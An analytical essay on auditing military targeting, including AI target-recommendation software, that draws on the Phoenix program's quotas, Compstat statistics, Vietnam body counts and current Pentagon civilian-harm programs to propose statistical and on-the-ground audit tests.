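Chance would almost never produce a gap this wide, yet the padding adds only 91 names to the national total, less than half a percent. So the 1969 national totals of 1,795, 1,790 and 1,839 prove nothing, even though they are close to the goal of 1,800. Two of them fell short of it, and no district officer could have controlled the national total. Reviewers in Saigon might have done so by rejecting fewer names near the end of a month.

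A proper test would need each district's quota for every month, along with its count before and after Saigon's review. The surviving database might supply accepted counts from July 1970, but the quotas would have to come from other documents.

Bunching would show that the quota affected the reports, but it wouldn't show that the extra names were false. An officer who was one name short might arrest a real cadre he had been watching, or he might save names for the next month once he had met his quota. If reviewers rejected late-month names more often than others, padding would be the more likely explanation.

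An office that knew about the audit in advance would aim for ten or eleven instead of eight. Totals of seven would still be missing, but the surplus would be harder to see without figures from before the quota. Commanders could also give the quota orally, leaving the auditor with no known threshold to test against.

The same test works for approval rules. If strikes expected to kill more than a certain number of civilians need a general's consent, an auditor can check whether too many estimates fall just below that number.

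### Counts that jump when a rule changes

A new definition can change a count faster than an underground movement changes. Phoenix's count fell by almost half when stricter criteria took effect in February 1969, but two campaigns ended at about the same time. Staff could have isolated the effect of the new criteria by applying both the old and new ones to the same reports for a few months and comparing the counts.

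This takes little work with software. An auditor keeps several thousand old files, runs every new version of the model on them and records how many pass the threshold. The auditor would notice the same day if a retrained model had raised the scores of innocent people, even if its threshold had not changed.

An auditor could apply such a test to recent American policy. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the Trump administration had broadened its target categories and lowered the level of authorization for lethal force. If the auditor had the date and wording of each change, they could count how many current targets would have failed the old rules.

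An army could hide a rule change from anyone who sees only the totals by phasing it in slowly or starting it on the first day of an offensive. Running old files through the model again would still reveal the change, unless engineers knew which files the auditor used and adjusted the model to give them the same results as before. An outside custodian should therefore hold the files. Such tests would not catch officers who began to apply an unchanged rule more loosely.

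### Shares that drift toward what nobody can check

Padding should be most common in the categories that outsiders find hardest to verify. In Phoenix, that category was the dead, whose share of the count more than doubled between 1968 and 1969. But the army's larger role could also have raised that share, so the auditor needs a comparison that only padding would affect.

Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, found one in American policing. The study concerns Compstat, which New York introduced in 1994. Under this system, police chiefs hold commanders responsible for crime figures at regular meetings. A commander can lower the figures by declaring a report "unfounded", meaning that the crime never happened. Eckhouse argues that police can do this more easily with rape than with other crimes because many people wrongly believe that false rape reports are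 common. The FBI records unfounded reports, so this kind of manipulation leaves a trace.

Eckhouse compared large cities before and after they adopted Compstat, using figures from 1990 to 2013. In simplified form, the model is

share unfounded = *β* × Compstat + city effect + year effect + other factors,

where Compstat is 0 before a city adopts the system and 1 afterwards. The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. The estimate of *β* was about 1.9 percentage points. Since the average share of rape reports declared unfounded was 6.8 percent, this is an increase of about 28 percent.

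Better record-keeping could also have raised the share, so Eckhouse ran the same test on car theft and murder. Neither showed a statistically significant change. Eckhouse describes those estimates as an order of magnitude smaller than the one for rape, but the published figures are between about a fifth and two-fifths of its size. The check therefore supports the finding less clearly than the text suggests, though the murder estimate has the opposite sign from the one for rape.

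The study also explains why honest officers might change their work. Patient investigation looks like idleness until it succeeds. Let *p* be its chance of success, *m* the chance that a supervisor checks, and *z* the penalty for having nothing to show. An officer who chooses patient work expects to lose

(1 − *p*)*mz*,

while an officer who makes easy arrests loses nothing. Outside New York, Compstat went with at least 3,500 extra arrests for minor offenses per city each year and no fall in serious crime. A Phoenix officer who spent months cultivating a source inside a party committee would have faced the same choice.

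Phoenix's defectors allow a rough version of Eckhouse's test. A separate government program received them, but deciding whether a defector counted as VCI required judgment. The CIA's October 1969 memo gives the monthly share of defectors counted as VCI, apparently excluding soldiers.

| Month | Share of defectors counted as VCI |
|---|---|
| January–October 1968, except March | 22% to 44% |
| March 1968 | 81% |
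| November 1968 | 50% |
| December 1968 | 51% |
| January 1969 | 36% |
| February 1969 | 30% |
| April–August 1969 | 17% to 28% |

The campaign that gave every province a quota began on October 20, 1968, and the share rose over the next two months, as it would if staff were relabeling ordinary defectors. But it fell in January, when the quotas still applied and the stricter criteria had not yet begun. The number of defectors was also growing, from about 730 in November to 1,030 in January and 1,600 in April, as implied by the CIA's percentages. An influx of ordinary villagers would lower the share regardless of what staff did. The November rise is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that staff padded the totals.

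An organization that expects this test can spread its padding evenly across the categories. It can also use methods that leave no trace. Police can record a rape as a lesser offense or discourage the victim from reporting it, so Eckhouse treats the rise in unfounded rapes as a lower bound on manipulation. An auditor could keep the choice of categories secret, but should write it down beforehand, because someone who tries 20 unrelated comparisons will find, on average, one that looks significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance.

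### Weapons and other physical traces

From December 1968 to May 1969, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division fought Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta. The Army reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, or nearly 15 deaths for each weapon. The journalist Kevin Buckley argued in *Newsweek* in 1972 that thousands of the dead had been civilians.

The Army explained that the division had killed many people at night or from the air, when soldiers could not easily collect weapons, and that many guerrillas had carried none. Yet an internal study by the Army's inspector general, also from 1972, estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 civilians had died. The journalist Nick Turse publicized that estimate widely in 2008. If the body count included all of those civilians, they made up 46 to 64 percent of it.

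The ratio was a good reason to investigate, but no one could have calculated the inspector general's number from it. An auditor would learn more by comparing units that fought in the same area and in the same way, such as infantry patrols in daylight. The ratio is also a better test for people reported as fighters than for Phoenix's tax collectors, who may never have carried a rifle. If software recommended a building as a rocket store, the auditor would look for rockets there.

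Soldiers can fake this evidence, as Colombian units did when they put weapons beside murdered civilians. Recording serial numbers would make it harder to use the same rifle twice, although a unit with a large stock of captured weapons could still plant a different one each time.

### Threshold logs and busy days

Software can record every change to the threshold or model version, the number of names commanders requested, the number analysts rejected, and the time each review took. An auditor can then check whether standards fell when commanders requested more names.

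Suppose the threshold dropped on 20 days out of 100. If 12 of those drops came on the 20 days when the supply of targets fell short of demand, and 8 came on the other 80, chance alone would produce such a pattern less than once in 100,000 times. There could still be an innocent reason, such as an offensive that brought in better intelligence as well as greater demand, so the auditor should re-examine a sample of names from those days.

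An army that knows about the test can leave the threshold unchanged and alter the data, or tell officers by telephone to attack people whose scores are below it. Sending the logs automatically to another agency would prevent the army from editing them later, but the logs would not include orders given by telephone. To detect those orders, the auditor would have to compare the scores of the people attacked with the threshold in force at the time.

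Outsiders cannot yet do this for Maven. Shabibi reports that the number of strikes in which its algorithms helped remains classified.

### Investigating after a strike

To learn who died, investigators have to visit the site, examine images and records, and talk to survivors. Their counts have often been higher than the official ones.

| Campaign | Official civilian deaths | Outside count | Outside count divided by official count |
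|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | at least 800 | more than 5,000 | about 6 |
| US strikes in Yemen, March–May 2025 | 153 | 208 | 1.4 |

The figures for Iraq and Syria come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *US-Led Coalition Admits Killing at Least 800 Civilians by Airstrikes*, which took the outside count from Airwars. Pentagon officials gave Congress the lower number for Yemen. The higher number appears in a paper from Brown University's Costs of War project and draws on site visits by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights.

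Both sides' counts could be wrong. The official Yemen total comes from only three strikes, which the military judged "more likely than not" to have harmed civilians. Singh and Ali (2026) reported that the military was still assessing 15 other incidents there as of February, so the gap may narrow. Outside investigators can also make mistakes, especially if relatives describe a fighter as a civilian. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, objects that the military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

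A count of civilian deaths may include every bystander and still leave out people who were targeted by mistake. If an army kills a man alone at home because it mistakenly believes he is a militant, it may record one dead militant and no civilian harm. Investigators auditing a recommender must therefore ask which person or building the army meant to hit and whether it had identified that target correctly, as well as who died nearby.

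The easiest way to evade an outcome audit is not to investigate. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, told senators in May 2026 that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). That case was the Minab school. The figure is a count of active investigations, not of mistakes. Another article by The Intercept (2026) reports that Cooper also said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Pentagon had stopped funding a database that could have helped.

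### What inspectors learned about Phoenix

American advisers were best placed to inspect Phoenix. Cooper, the former adviser in the Mekong Delta, wrote that advisers saw the program's incompetence but failed to notice that Saigon was using it against political opponents. Those who did raise the possibility were told that internal security was a Vietnamese matter. Advisers also seldom learned what happened to prisoners after capture.

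Cooper cites a classified report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that put the program's cost at $80 million. He thought the real figure must exceed $100 million once it included advisers' salaries, training, housing and vehicles. An accountant could determine the cost without learning whether any of the prisoners belonged to the VCI.

The House hearings of July 1971 produced admissions of abuse but no error rate. William Colby called the American role advisory, but Belair's report lists large exceptions. American military personnel helped prepare dossiers on suspects, and troops helped hunt them down.

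Colby reported 20,587 deaths since 1968, but the figures for each period in Belair's article add up to 20,497. The newspaper may have reversed two digits, since the total would match if the figure for early 1971 were 3,650 instead of 3,560. That error would not explain why Colby's figure for 1968, 2,559, was about 300 higher than the one the CIA gave in its 1969 memo and its 1973 briefing book.

The memo also contained the monthly figures needed to test for the effects of the quotas and the new criteria. It was secret, and the CIA did not release it until 2004, so the subcommittee could not have debated those figures in public.

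Clemson University's bibliography lists three days of Senate testimony on Colby's nomination in July 1973, which again included considerable discussion of Phoenix. One witness was Samuel Adams, a former CIA analyst who told a House committee in 1975 that the military had falsified its estimates of enemy troop strength. If he was right, an auditor could not have relied on those estimates to check official loss figures. The House committee formally published only the recommendations from its final report, and most of the rest became public through a leak.

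### The Pentagon's civilian harm offices

The US military built an organization for some of this work. A 2022 plan with 133 actions called for staff in the regional commands, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a shared database and "red teams" to challenge proposed targets. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four.

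Progress then stopped. Officials proposed eliminating or shrinking much of the program, and many parts of the military stopped work on it without waiting for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision. The Army ended funding for the database before its planned launch in October 2025 and halted red-team training. The Center lost many of its staff and leaders. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key civilian protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Such a tool could help a small staff sort reports, but it would add little independent evidence if it used the same records that had led to the strike.

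ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the whole program shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command, which ran the Iran war, had 16 of these staff and said it needed at least nine, but was left with one.

The Pentagon disputes the charge that it abandoned the work, saying it kept the Center running throughout the 2025 fiscal year (Department of War, 2026). Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganization. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told him the Army was breaking the law that requires the program.

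There were signs of a partial reversal by August. In April, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, a grandson of William Colby, had proposed restarting the program with 70 full-time staff, which commanders supported, according to ProPublica. But in September, no American delegation attended a NATO meeting of a civilian protection group that the United States had helped found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

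### Rules and proposals for AI targeting

The main Pentagon rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It mainly covers weapons, so software that gives a human officer a list of targets can fall outside it. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a critic who points out that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress. A memorandum from President Trump also calls for "rigorous oversight" of military AI.

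Congress has so far been poorly informed. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that senior members did not know how the military was using AI in Iran. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human was involved in every strike decision. He may be right, but human approval alone does not show that anyone checked the evidence.

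A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 would require human oversight of intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would prevent one model from being used to confirm another's targets, but it would not guarantee an independent check. An outdated database entry written by a person would qualify as a source, and so would an informant whose report was used to train the model.

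A draft House amendment by Ansari (2026) comes closer to an audit. It would require an unclassified report, with an optional classified annex, on whether AI systems had produced false positives, false negatives or other errors, and what the consequences were. But without a requirement to investigate a random sample, the military could report only the errors it happened to discover.

Israel's military has an internal fact-finding team that examines suspected violations and sends its findings to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer. The Advocate General's office also advises commanders on targeting, so it may have to judge decisions that its own lawyers supported.

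The system can work quickly. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, the army announced within days that its forces had mistaken them for militants, and it dismissed two officers. But the victims worked for a well-known international charity that had coordinated their journey with the army. When a Gazan is killed at home as a suspected militant, there is seldom such clear proof of who he was.

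### Secrecy, speed and a possible division of work

Military officials have a reasonable case for secrecy. If an army publishes its threshold or the phone habits its model flags, militants can change their behavior. Publishing files may also expose informants. But an inspector with a security clearance can read all of this in private and later release error rates without the details that would help an enemy. The inspector general's May report appeared with its sensitive passages blacked out.

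Officials also argue that war leaves no time for audits. Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee that Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. A commander facing an enemy missile launcher may not be able to wait for a second opinion. Just Security counters that this speed leaves less time for human review and assessing civilian casualties.

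Auditors can test totals and logs after a strike, which avoids much of this conflict because the tests don't delay the strike. Investigations on the ground are slower, but they can also begin afterwards. Many commanders see no conflict between care and military success. When Hegseth asked about cutting the civilian harm program, Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification". Nine commands chose the option that kept the most staff, and two refused all the proposed cuts.

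No existing body has both full access and full independence. The inspector general can see classified files, but the administration dismissed the previous one, and Just Security reports concerns about his successor's political independence. The office can only recommend changes. When it asked for a plan to ensure the Pentagon followed the law on civilian harm, the policy chief did not agree that one was needed.

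The General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office, answers to Congress. GAO auditors reviewed the civilian harm plan in 2024, so they have some experience with the subject, but they would need access to targeting logs. Groups such as Mwatana can reach witnesses who may not trust an American officer, but they cannot tell whom the military meant to hit.

These groups could divide the work. Outside investigators would give the GAO the names, places and dates they had collected. The GAO's cleared staff would match these with the military's intended targets and publish how many of those targets the outside evidence contradicted. This would keep secret target names from the investigators and stop the military from choosing which deaths to examine. A commander could still defeat this audit by withholding files, so the GAO would also have to publish how many cases it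 could not match.
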